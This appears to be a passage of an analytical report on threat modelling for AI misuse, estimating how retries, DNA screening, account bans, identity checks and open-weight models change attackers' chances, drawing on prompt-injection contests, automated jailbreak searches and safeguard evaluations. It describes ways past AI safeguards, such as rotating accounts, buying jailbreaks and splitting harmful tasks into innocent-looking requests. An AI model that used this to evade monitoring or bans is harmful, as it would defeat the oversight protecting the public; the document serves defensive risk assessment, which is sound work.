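Laboratory trials can't show how a real group behaves after years of failure. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2011) uses interviews with former members to reconstruct how a Japanese religious group tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The group had money, its own buildings and members with scientific training.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. The group released what it believed were biological weapons several times without causing a confirmed death. Its chemical programme produced a nerve agent, which the group used to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

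In the biological releases, the group acted on a false positive. It treated its product as ready and took the risk of using it in public, where the lack of casualties revealed little about what had gone wrong.

The group continued despite accidents in both programmes. In 1994, neighbours complained about fumes from one of its sites. In January 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces nearby, and the group destroyed much of its stock. The police had still not raided the site when the group attacked the subway that March with hastily made material.

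The complaints did not end the campaign, so they don't count towards d. But they led to the discovery that caused the group to lose much of its stock, and the simple formula for detection leaves out that kind of loss.

Because the group moved to chemical weapons, analysts who estimated k for the biological pathway alone could have correctly predicted that pathway's failure and still missed the attack. A threat model for a group with this much money and commitment needs to allow for a change of pathway after repeated failure. But Aum Shinrikyo is a single case, and it is well documented because its attacks succeeded. Groups that gave up after one or two failures may have left no record.

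### Screening each DNA order

Someone who needs synthetic DNA usually has to buy it, and suppliers can check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. CSIS calls this screening a chokepoint because it happens where digital instructions become physical material. It can work no matter how good the customer's AI model is.

Screening is repeated whenever a failed attempt leads to a new order. Let s be the chance that screening stops an order and p the chance that the attempt then succeeds. If every attempt needs a new order and the first refusal ends the campaign, the chance of success within k attempts is

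(1 − s)p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − s)(1 − p)

This formula differs slightly from the earlier one for detection because screening comes before the attempt and can stop an attempt that would have worked. The table shows the chance of success within four attempts when p is 10%. The middle column assumes the supplier screens only the first order.

| Chance that screening stops an order | Screening the first order only | Screening every order |
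|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 10% | 31% | 27% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% |

With only four attempts, weak screening makes little difference even when suppliers repeat it. Raising s from 10% to 50% on the first order alone helps much more, lowering the chance of success from 31% to 17%.

The last column probably overstates the benefit of repetition because it treats each check as independent. If a supplier's system doesn't recognise a sequence the first time, it will probably miss it again. Repeat orders are more likely to be detected when the supplier keeps records and a person reviews them, since an unusual pattern may stand out even though each order passed. Screening can't catch some retries because they need no new DNA.

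CSIS described an update to the US government's 2023 screening framework as overdue and unfinished. According to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. The new rules' effect on retries will depend partly on whether suppliers have to keep and review records of repeat orders.

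### Automated laboratories

Robots could make physical steps much easier to retry. In 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, reported on a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's machines to carry out. Over six rounds, the machines tested more than 36,000 versions of a protein-making mixture, far more than a novice could test by hand, and the project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

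The number of rounds matters as much as the number of tests. Each round of the Ginkgo project contained about 6,000 tests on average, so GPT-5 could use earlier results to revise its approach only five times. With Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds. In both projects, AI helped choose what to try next, and in the Ginkgo project automation also reduced the work needed for each test.

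The Ginkgo project was well suited to automation because each test was small and a machine could measure how well it had worked. Many laboratory steps take longer, need more handling or have results that are harder to measure. The low cost of those 36,000 tests is therefore weak evidence about the cost of repeating a whole sequence of steps like the one in the Active Site trial.

A customer of an automated laboratory also has to tell the operator what work they want done. The operator can check the customer's identity, refuse the work and keep a record of every failure. Someone working alone in a private room faces none of these checks. Moving retries to a commercial laboratory could therefore lower c, the cost of an attempt, while raising d.

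How far d rises depends on what the operator reviews. If each of 36,000 tests had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of prompting a review that ended the campaign, the customer would have about a 3% chance of finishing them all. But an operator is more likely to review a whole round at once. With six rounds and a 30% chance of detection in each, the customer would have about a 12% chance of finishing undetected. That chance would be higher if a reviewer who misunderstood the purpose of the first round approved the rest for the same reason. If nobody reviews the work, the customer can retry cheaply with no added risk.

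A well-supervised commercial laboratory may therefore be a worse place for a novice to retry than its low price suggests. A state or large organisation can buy its own machines and avoid outside review. Setup would cost much more, but each further attempt could then be cheap and private. So automation is more likely to raise k for actors who already have money and expertise than for the novices in the Active Site trial.

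## Retrying against AI safeguards and account bans

Sending the same request to an AI model again costs a few cents at most. But the company that runs the model can see the request and controls the user's access, so a user who fails repeatedly may lose an account worth far more than the requests cost.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that responds more harshly as a user's failed attempts add up. One classifier checks each request and another checks the request together with the model's answer, and either can block the exchange and log it. The developer temporarily suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then issues a warning, then bans the account. If the log is serious enough, an employee reviews it and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks customers' identities, so a banned user will struggle to open another account and may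 attract suspicion by trying.

Under these rules, the cost of a failed attempt depends on how many came before it. If the fifth flag (a logged suspicious request) triggers a ban, the first four cost almost nothing and the fifth costs as much as replacing the account. The average cost per flag is a fifth of the cost of a new account.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) discusses the same limits for people who copy a model by training another on its answers. The number of requests they can make, which the paper calls their query budget, depends on their money, on the provider's quotas and monitoring, and on how well they can get around both. An analyst therefore can't determine k, the number of attempts, from a provider's published rules alone.

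### Charging testers for bans

Bans make safeguards awkward to test. If a developer kept banning its own testers, the testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and results would vary more between tests. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose measuring bans separately from other safeguards.

In the main evaluation, testers try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests chosen by specialists. All safeguards except bans are active. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the evaluators say so and add time to that tester's total. The tester can carry on but still has a reason to avoid such actions.

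A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add. Another team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of checks.

The two evaluations together produce a curve for each tester relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how helpful it is compared with the same model's answer without safeguards. The developer combines the curves to estimate E(r), the total time an actor would need to evade the safeguards for r requests.

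Testers have some advantages over a real novice. They can submit an answer for grading every five minutes without penalty and learn its score, whereas a novice might discover a wrong answer only after weeks in a laboratory. Testers can also start with the easiest requests. Clymer and colleagues accept these advantages because they make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is a safer error than overestimating them.

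Testers would have too large an advantage if one successful method let them complete all the requests in an afternoon. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and the researchers assume that a real novice can't use more than three answers a day. During the evaluation, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, and testers may then have to find a new method.

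### From delay to risk

Let Q be the number of requests an actor makes per day when no safeguards are in the way, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a campaign of t days succeeds with an unsafeguarded model, and p_post(t) the chance with a safeguarded one. Clymer and colleagues relate them as follows:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The actor reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. At 10 requests a day, 200 requests take 20 days. If the safeguards add 30 days, the actor has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 without them.

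Those 30 days might consist of six days spent looking for ways past the filters and eight bans that each caused a three-day delay. If a new account took only an hour to obtain, the eight bans would add eight hours, and the same chance of success would come on about day 7. The filters and the number of bans are the same in both cases, so the identity check accounts for nearly all of the difference.

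A delay reduces risk only if it causes some actors to give up. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate how long actors are willing to continue. The table shows how delaying success from day 20 to day 50 affects three invented groups.

| Half of the remaining actors give up every | Still trying on day 20 | Still trying on day 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 25% | 3% | 88% |
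| 30 days | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| 365 days | 96% | 91% | 6% |

The same safeguards remove most of the risk posed by impatient people but very little of the risk posed by a group as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo. An estimate of E(r) is therefore of little use without an estimate of the actor's patience.

The average delay can also be misleading. Suppose half the actors find a working method immediately and the other half need 60 days, so the average delay is still 30 days. If half of those remaining give up every 30 days, about 39% of actors will last long enough, compared with 31% if everyone faced a 30-day delay. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, so a full calculation should average the results over its possible values instead of using only its mean.

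The final step calculates the uplift, which is the risk from the safeguarded model minus the risk if the developer had released no model. In each case, risk is the expected number of campaigns, multiplied by the damage from each success and by the chance of success, averaged over how long actors persist.

Equation 2 in the paper, the formula for the case with no model, appears to contain a mistake. By the paper's definitions, it should use p_none, the chance of success without the AI assistant. As printed in May 2025, it uses p_pre, the chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant.

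For example, suppose half the remaining actors give up every 30 days, and one in ten of those who finish the work succeeds. The work takes 20 days with an unsafeguarded model, 50 with a safeguarded one and 80 without AI. Out of 1,000 campaigns, about 63 succeed in the first case, 31.5 in the second and 15.75 in the third. The uplift from the safeguarded model is 31.5 − 15.75, or 15.75 extra successes. The printed formula gives 31.5 − 63, or −31.5. Safeguards can only delay success in this mathematical model, so the printed formula could never give a positive uplift, and every safeguarded AI model would appear safe.

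Even the corrected formula can give a negative uplift. If the safeguards added 90 days, the work would take 110 days with the model and 80 without it. The model would appear to reduce risk by slowing actors down. Some actors may lose time this way, but others would soon give up on the model and work without it, so a cautious analyst would count a negative uplift as zero.

### Testing the six assumptions

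Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The calculation assumes that no novice can cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks. That assumption is reasonable for most laboratory work, but much less so for a software attack that an agent can finish in hours. The researchers say their approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen too fast for the developer to respond.

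It also assumes that a fixed number of campaigns start each year, evenly spread, and that each is independent of the others. One published jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) could undermine both assumptions, because it helps many actors at once and may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If the number of campaigns and each one's chance of success stay the same, a link between campaigns doesn't change the average harm, but it does make successes more likely to cluster, with several in one year and none in most others.

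The researchers simulated the release of a jailbreak that works for any request. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. But they assumed that the release wouldn't change how many campaigns start or when. A rush of new actors could shorten the three months considerably.

A fourth assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how much time a campaign takes. An easier route may also lead more people to start. If the safeguarded model in the example raised the number of campaigns from 1,000 to 2,000, there would be 63 successes, and the uplift would triple from 15.75 to 47.25.

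A novice with almost $30,000 could buy a jailbreak instead of spending time looking for one. The hypothetical developer tries to prevent this by paying for reported jailbreaks, and by buying them on black markets when a novice could afford them.

Reports to the authorities are another reason time is an incomplete measure. The main evaluation treats every ban as a delay, but an arrest ends the campaign. If each of eight bans carried a 10% chance of a report that led to an arrest, only 43% of actors would get through all eight. The fear of a report may also deter some people from starting. Because the evaluation leaves out arrests, it errs towards overestimating risk.

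The fifth assumption is that an actor makes the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A real user who was refused might look for the answer in a textbook or ask another company's model. The evaluation would then overestimate the delay and underestimate the risk.

Finally, the calculation assumes that actors make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. This works fairly well for laboratory advice, because the bench work takes so long that extra answers are of limited use. It doesn't work for software, where one agent run can involve hundreds of requests and the actor may want a thousand runs. As Q grows, r/Q shrinks towards zero, so the delay for software attacks is almost entirely E(r), which depends on how well the safeguards and bans work.

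### How many tries it takes

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that recorded every failed attempt. Participants wrote emails meant to trick an AI email assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for, an attack called prompt injection. In the main phase, which began in December 2024, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

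The researchers counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The table covers three kinds of defence. The text classifier looks for injected instructions in the email. TaskTracker checks a language model's internal activity before and after it reads the email for signs that the model has drifted from its task. The judge is a language model that reads the email and flags attacks. The last column covers one scenario, in which the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and teams had to extract a figure from another email.

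| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Reported spread | Teams that eventually succeeded in one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | ±426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | ±519 | 44% |
| Language-model judge | 506 | ±948 | 32% |

These averages, like the median numbers of attempts in the Active Site trial, leave out everyone who never succeeded. In the last column's scenario, about two-thirds of the teams that tried to beat the judge never did. Treating 506 as the typical number of attempts needed to beat it would therefore underestimate the defence.

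The number of submissions needed also varied widely between teams. If every submission had the same chance of success, the spread (presumably a standard deviation) would be about as large as the average, but for the text classifier it is nearly five times the average. Many teams probably succeeded in far fewer than 89 submissions, while a few needed many more. Some of this variation comes from teams that developed a method in one scenario and reused it in the next.

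Participants knew which defences they faced, learned how far each submission had got, and faced no penalty for failed submissions. The defences detected about half of the submissions that reached the assistant. If a live service detected attempts at that rate and banned an account at the fifth flag, an attacker would lose an account about every ten submissions. The averages in the table would then correspond to about 9, 16 and 51 lost accounts.

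Avoiding detection also made the attacks less effective. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the submissions that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed. About 21,400 detected submissions would have succeeded without the defences, compared with about 3,000 that did succeed. An attacker who writes more cautiously to avoid a ban may therefore need more attempts.

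These figures are only a rough guide to misuse. Unlike someone who sends a malicious email to another person's assistant, someone who asks a model for harmful help has an account with the AI provider to lose, and faces different safeguards. The contest is more useful for showing that averages can mislead than for estimating k.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that triggered many flags. The institute had run it on accounts exempt from bans.

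The automated search in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes much closer to misuse. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, hired the security firm Gray Swan to run the search. Gray Swan's system sent up to 200 messages per scenario, each counted as one attempt, and could spread them over several conversations. There were 50 scenarios in biology, 50 in chemistry and 100 in cyber. In biology and chemistry, an answer counted as a success only if it earned about 70% of the points on a detailed marking scheme.

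Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the system broke most of the cyber scenarios because 200 attempts can turn a tiny success rate into a substantial one. If all scenarios were equally hard, a success rate of 0.35% per attempt would break half of them, and a rate of 1% would break 87%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so the same average rate would break fewer.

Bans would reduce these figures sharply. If each attempt has a 0.35% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of success within 200 attempts falls from 50% to 24%. With a 5% chance of ending the campaign, it falls to about 7%. The share of scenarios broken in 200 attempts without bans would therefore greatly overstate what one person could achieve on a closely monitored service, but it would be more realistic for someone who can replace accounts easily.

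### What a ban costs

A ban costs the user whatever it takes to get access again. Let u be the share of attempts that lead to a flag, f the number of flags that leads to a ban, and A the cost of a replacement account, including the value of the time it takes. Bans then add an average of

uA / f

to the cost of each attempt. If half of all attempts lead to a flag and the fifth flag leads to a ban, this is a tenth of the cost of an account.

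An actor who needs 506 attempts, the average against the language-model judge, would need about 51 new accounts. Bans would add about $51 to the actor's costs at an invented price of $1 per account, and about $25,300 at $500 per account, which is most of the money available to the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example. Time may matter more than money. If each new account takes three days, 51 of them take about five months.

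The number of accounts a person can hold matters as much as their price. Someone with ten accounts can make ten times as many flagged requests before losing them all, unless the developer notices that the accounts belong to the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) says its defence, which looks for harmful patterns across a user's requests, works only if the developer can link that user's sessions. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway identities more expensive.

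That matters because an actor can break a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. The same paper cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which the operator split intrusions into many plausible requests. The case suggests that a developer can act against linked accounts. But Anthropic didn't specify how the operator distributed the work across identities, so the case provides no estimate of how many accounts the operator used or what the bans cost.

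*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how common it is to use several accounts. It studied 513 open-source projects that let other software use the free access AI companies offer through their websites and apps. The projects contained 1,588 separate routes to a model, and on 304 of these (19.1%) the software could choose between accounts or rotate through them. About 93% of the projects dated from 2026.

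The people who built these projects mostly wanted free use of a model. The study gives no account prices, but it shows that software for managing several accounts is easy to find, so an analyst shouldn't assume that only a skilled actor could use more than one account.

Services also differ in whether they have rules against this. Hou and colleagues examined the terms of 62 services and found that 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims to free access. Such a rule has little effect unless the company can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Some services offer free access without an account, so the company can ban only a device or a connection.

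Shared access can shift the burden of a ban onto other people. When many people use a model through one intermediary, the AI company may see only the intermediary's accounts. Banning those accounts affects everyone who relies on them, and the intermediary has to replace them. The person who made the harmful requests may lose only a few hours. However, the intermediary can see that person's requests and has a reason to exclude anyone who keeps causing bans.

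### The case for identity checks

Developers can stop an actor who has to make many harmful requests without detecting every one. If a campaign needs 200 requests and the developer has a 2% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is 98%. If noticing one leads to a permanent ban and perhaps a police investigation, fewer than one campaign in 50 will finish.

The same monitoring is almost useless if the actor can open another account. Over 200 requests, the actor would lose about four accounts and continue after each ban. With an identity check, the monitoring would probably end the campaign, because the person has only one identity to use. The check also gives the authorities a name. Banks already have to run such checks under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, so a developer could rely partly on the customer's payment details.

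The benefit is much smaller when an actor needs only a few answers. With five requests, the chance of detection falls from 98% to about 10%. This could become a serious problem as models improve, since one answer may then provide what now takes dozens of exchanges.

The 98% figure assumes that each request is a separate chance to detect the actor, but detection may also fail on every request for the same reason. If one way of wording requests hides them all from the monitoring system, 200 requests are no more likely to reveal the actor than one. Using several different monitors and having people review a sample of ordinary traffic reduce this risk, but neither removes it.

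Even a good detection system can fail when many people try to get past it. If 200 people tried in a year, each with a 1.8% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would escape is about 97%. But the developer would have caught nearly all the others, and that many cases would be a clear warning to tighten access before more people tried.

Safeguards against retrying also burden innocent users. If monitoring wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, a vaccine researcher who makes 50 requests on each of 250 working days would receive about 12 false flags a year, enough to lose an account under an automatic five-flag rule. At the same rate, a service with a million requests a day would have about 1,000 false flags to review daily. A developer can reduce wrongful bans by banning fewer people, but this also makes it easier for actors who intend harm to try again. If it bans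 too readily, it may lose legitimate researchers to a competitor with weaker checks.

Developers can reduce this burden by checking only the users who need sensitive abilities. A company could give everyone a model with little specialised biological knowledge and offer a more capable one to verified researchers. This is harder for cybersecurity, because the skills used to find and exploit flaws overlap heavily with ordinary programming, and checking every programmer's identity would affect far more people. But the main danger from AI in everyday cybercrime is a large volume of low-effort attacks, so a developer can do a lot of good by catching most of them.

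People can also get past identity checks with a stolen or borrowed identity. Suppose each identity allows about ten attempts before a ban, and each attempt has a 1.1% chance of success. One identity gives a 10% chance of at least one success, and three give 28%. The checks therefore help more when a second identity is harder to get. A determined group will usually have more identities available than a person acting alone.

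### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures binds the user of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't log them, flag them or ban the person making them. It also can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. The user decides whether to run any separate filters.

Refusal training still has some effect, because it is part of the model itself. According to the Beam report, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average. But a user who runs the model privately can ask again and pay only for the computing. If every request had the same 11.1% chance of an answer, ten tries would give a 69% chance of at least one answer. The real figure is probably lower, because refusals cluster on some requests. Reflection also counts partial and general answers as failures to refuse, so an answer isn't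 necessarily useful.

The user can also change the model. Reflection released Beam's weights under a licence that permits modification, and it presents Beam as a starting point for further training. A modified copy may therefore comply with requests that the original model refused in testing. Private users with the weights could also make more than the 200 attempts that the evaluators chose for the Gray Swan test.

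Running a large model costs some money. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and takes up roughly 250 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed, so most would have to rent one. The rental company could close their account, but it may see only that they are using its machines, not what they ask the model. Once the model is running, each additional attempt costs very little.

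Retrying can't give a model an ability it lacks. When Irregular tested Beam, the model succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual cyber tasks, depending on the category, but didn't complete any of the longer attack scenarios. In biology, all 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored above an expert reference level of 31% on a written test about laboratory work with human pathogens. An actor using one of them would still have to find out in a laboratory which answers were right.

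Actors may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that a company monitors and a weaker one that nobody monitors. Suppose the stronger model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign. The actor's overall chance of success is then 34%, as calculated earlier. An open-weight model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts gives the same chance after about 42 tries, and further tries raise it. The weaker model is therefore the better choice for anyone who can make more tries than that and can tell when one has worked.

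This choice also affects the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, who leave open-weight models out of their safety case. In the earlier example, the work took 50 days with the safeguarded model and 80 without AI. If actors could finish in 35 days with an open-weight model, few sensible ones would spend 50 days evading bans. The safeguarded model would then add no risk, and its developer could correctly report zero uplift. But 45% of actors would last long enough to finish with the open-weight model, compared with 16% without AI. Stronger bans on the safeguarded model wouldn't change that, because those actors wouldn't be using it.

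## Choosing the number of attempts a threat model assumes

A threat model needs a value of k, the number of attempts, for every step on the pathway. For example, k might be two for a laboratory step and several thousand for work on a private copy of a program. The choice of k can affect the result as much as the success rate does, so an analyst should be able to explain where the value came from.

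### From a budget to an attempt count

An analyst can derive k in five stages:

1. Name the actor, and state their money, their time and how many attempts they can run at once.
2. Split the pathway into steps. For each, note whether the actor can recognise success and whether the target returns to its starting state.
3. Price a retry at each step in money, time and the chance of detection.
4. Work out how many attempts each of these three limits allows, and take the smallest number.
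5. Read the evaluation at that number of attempts.

A budget of B pays for B/c attempts that cost c each. The time available allows m × T/t attempts, as before. The risk of detection can be converted only roughly into a number of attempts, because an actor may be caught after one failure or escape notice for months. If p, the success rate per attempt, is much smaller than d, the detection probability, an actor who keeps going until caught is about as likely to succeed as one who makes 1/d attempts with no risk of detection. A 5% chance of detection is then equivalent to a limit of about 20 attempts. The equivalent limit is lower when p is close to d.

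An actor with $30,000, roughly the upper limit for the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, could buy about 7,900 runs at $3.81 each or about 750 at $40.18, the average prices of Irregular's two challenges. Suppose each run takes an hour, the actor can keep four going at once for 30 days, and each failure on the live target has a 5% chance of ending the campaign.

| Limit | $3.81 runs on a private copy | $40.18 runs on a private copy | $40.18 runs on a live target |
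|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 7,874 | 746 | 746 |
| Time | 2,880 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Detection | no limit | no limit | about 15 |
| Attempts to assume | 2,880 | 746 | about 15 |

At the 4.16% success rate Irregular measured for the more expensive challenge, the actor is almost certain to succeed on the private copy and has a 46% chance on the live target.

The tightest limit on the number of attempts, k, may be something evaluators never test. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) ask why AI models that write convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) had not produced a visible surge in phishing. One industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free web domain registration service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the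 emails probably wasn't the bottleneck, though slow adoption of AI could also explain the figures. If a phishing operation needs a new domain for each batch of emails, the supply of domains sets k, and making the emails easier to write hardly changes it.

Estimating an actor's chance of success over the chosen k attempts can be expensive, especially when the agent never succeeds in testing. To be 95% confident that an actor with k independent attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, evaluators need about 28 failed runs, with no successes, for every attempt the actor can make. That is 57 runs for two attempts and about 21,000 for 746 attempts, which would cost around $850,000 at $40.18 per run. Few evaluators will pay that much, so they should report how high the actor's chance of success could still be instead of treating a handful of failures as evidence that it is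 zero.

### Combining the steps

If the actor has to complete every step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the pathway is the product of the chances for each step:

[1 − (1 − p₁)^k₁] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^k₂] × …

Consider an invented pathway with a digital step that succeeds in 5% of attempts and a physical step that succeeds in 30%.

| Digital attempts | Physical attempts | Chance of completing both steps |
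|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 2 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 3 | 65% |

If the actor can make 100 digital attempts and two physical ones, the chance of success is 51%. Assuming one attempt at each step understates that chance about 34-fold, while assuming 100 at each almost doubles it. Assuming ten at each gives 39%, which is closer to 51% only because allowing too many physical attempts partly offsets allowing too few digital ones.

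In the table, another 900 digital attempts add less than half a percentage point, while a third physical attempt adds nearly 15 points. An analyst who is unsure whether the actor can make two or three physical attempts should therefore settle that before refining the estimate of digital attempts.

The formula assumes that the actor keeps the result of a completed step. If each failure at the physical step instead uses up the digital result, the actor needs another digital success before trying again. With 100 digital attempts in total, this lowers the chance of success only from 51% to 50%, because the actor can usually produce a second result. With 20, the chance falls from 33% to 25%.

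The order of the steps can matter far more. Suppose the physical step comes first, and each failure at the digital step destroys the physical product. If the actor has the resources for two physical attempts and 100 digital ones, it can use at most two of the digital attempts, because each product allows only one. The chance of completing the pathway is then 3%, compared with 51% if the product survives digital failures.

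Steps may also share one budget. Suppose the actor has $10,000, a digital attempt costs $40 and a physical attempt costs $3,000. If the actor does the digital step first, stops as soon as it works and spends the rest on physical attempts, the chance of success is 61%. If they had to divide the money in advance, the best split would be 100 digital attempts and two physical ones, for a 51% chance. An analyst who gave each step the whole budget would count the same money twice, allowing 250 digital attempts and three physical ones, and would overestimate the chance at 66%. The same reasoning applies to time, as in the Active Site trial, where finishing one task sooner left more weeks for the next.

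### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The same problem arises in an older dispute about nuclear terrorism, which involves a pathway with more steps. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, the political scientist John Mueller (2008) describes a series of twenty hurdles that a group would have to clear to build and use a nuclear bomb, including theft, transport, assembly and detonation. His book *Atomic Obsession* (2009) concludes that nuclear weapons are out of reach for terrorists.

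Others thought the danger was much greater. According to Times Higher Education's review of *Atomic Obsession*, a US commission interviewed more than 250 people and concluded in 2008 that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently. Harvard's Belfer Center replied to the sceptics by contrasting Mueller's claim that the likelihood is "vanishingly small" with the fears of senior American officials. Critics also argue that even a small probability justifies great effort when the harm would be catastrophic.

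The probability of success depends heavily on whether a group gets only one try at each hurdle. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each try at any hurdle has a 50% chance of success.

| Tries allowed | Chance of clearing all twenty hurdles |
|---|---|
| One at every hurdle | about 1 in a million |
| Two at every hurdle | about 1 in 315 |
| Three at every hurdle | about 1 in 14 |
| Three at ten hurdles, one at the other ten | about 1 in 3,900 |
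| Unlimited at ten hurdles, one at the other ten | about 1 in 1,000 |

A second or third try has such a large effect because it helps at every hurdle. But the last row supports Mueller, because the ten hurdles that allow only one try keep the chance near one in a thousand, however often the group can retry the other ten.

Assuming a single try is reasonable where failure alerts the authorities or loses material the group can't replace. A failed theft is likely to lead to tighter security, and a group that loses its material at a border probably has no more. Assuming a single try is less reasonable for private preparation, such as recruiting a specialist or practising a manufacturing technique with harmless material. Multiplying twenty single-try probabilities therefore underestimates the group's chances at some hurdles, while allowing three tries at every hurdle overestimates them at others.

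Groups also differ in ability. If one group in 100 had a 90% chance at every hurdle, it would clear all twenty 12% of the time with one try at each. Even if the other 99 had no chance at all, the average chance across all 100 groups would be more than a thousand times one in a million. So even when a long chain makes an average group's chance negligible, an exceptional group may still succeed.

### A fixed number for each domain

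AI evaluators often choose one number of attempts for a whole subject. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model that Meta released for anyone to download. For cyber tasks, Meta gave the model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. For chemistry and biology, it reported average scores, which correspond to a single attempt.

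Meta gives four reasons for this choice. Cyber challenges have a clear success or failure, they often have several solutions, real attackers have more than one opportunity, and other cybersecurity researchers evaluate models the same way. These are good reasons for allowing retries in cyber, but they don't show that the number should be ten. Someone running 15-minute attempts one after another could make about 2,900 in 30 days.

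A fixed k makes it easier to compare models, which was Meta's main purpose. On the 40 Cybench challenges, its model solved ten, and three other downloadable models solved between seven and eleven. But the ranking can depend on k. Suppose one model succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task, while another always solves 20% of tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the second model leads 20% to 10%, but with ten, the first leads 65% to 20%.

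Ten failed attempts are also weak evidence of safety. Meta's model didn't take over any of ten practice machines, even with detailed hints. But ten failures on a machine are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt on that machine. The model completed an average of 41% of the intermediate steps, which can help an analyst judge how close it came.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most harm someone could do with gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for download. They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

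For cybersecurity, they reported success within 12 attempts on capture-the-flag challenges. An adversary with that much money could afford far more, since even $1 million would buy almost 25,000 runs at $40.18. The researchers therefore also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

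When α is 1, this is the simple formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means that each further attempt adds less, because the failures are correlated. Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They don't print the values of p and α, but if p were 10%, independent attempts would reach 75% after 14 tries. Needing 367 would then imply an α of about 0.44, making 367 related attempts equivalent to only about 13 independent ones.

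The figure of 367 is an extrapolation that the researchers call naive. The curve approaches 100% for any positive p and α, so the estimate depends on the model eventually solving every challenge. If the model can't solve some challenges, as in the reverse-engineering tests, the true number could be much higher, or no number of attempts might be enough.

Wallace and colleagues judged that this many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced actors working on a private copy, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The distinction is sound, but an actor working on a private copy may not need many resources, since 367 runs would cost between about $1,400 and $14,700 at Irregular's prices. On a live system, an actor could expect to get through that many failures only if fewer than about one failure in 370 ended the campaign.

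For biology, the researchers instead put the same multiple-choice question to several copies of the model and took the most common answer. This didn't improve the model's score on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Pass@k would have counted a question as solved if any copy answered correctly, which assumes that the user can recognise the right answer. Voting doesn't require that ability, so it is closer to a novice's position. But it helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, and it doesn't measure how often someone could repeat the laboratory work.

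### A budget, a curve or a worst case

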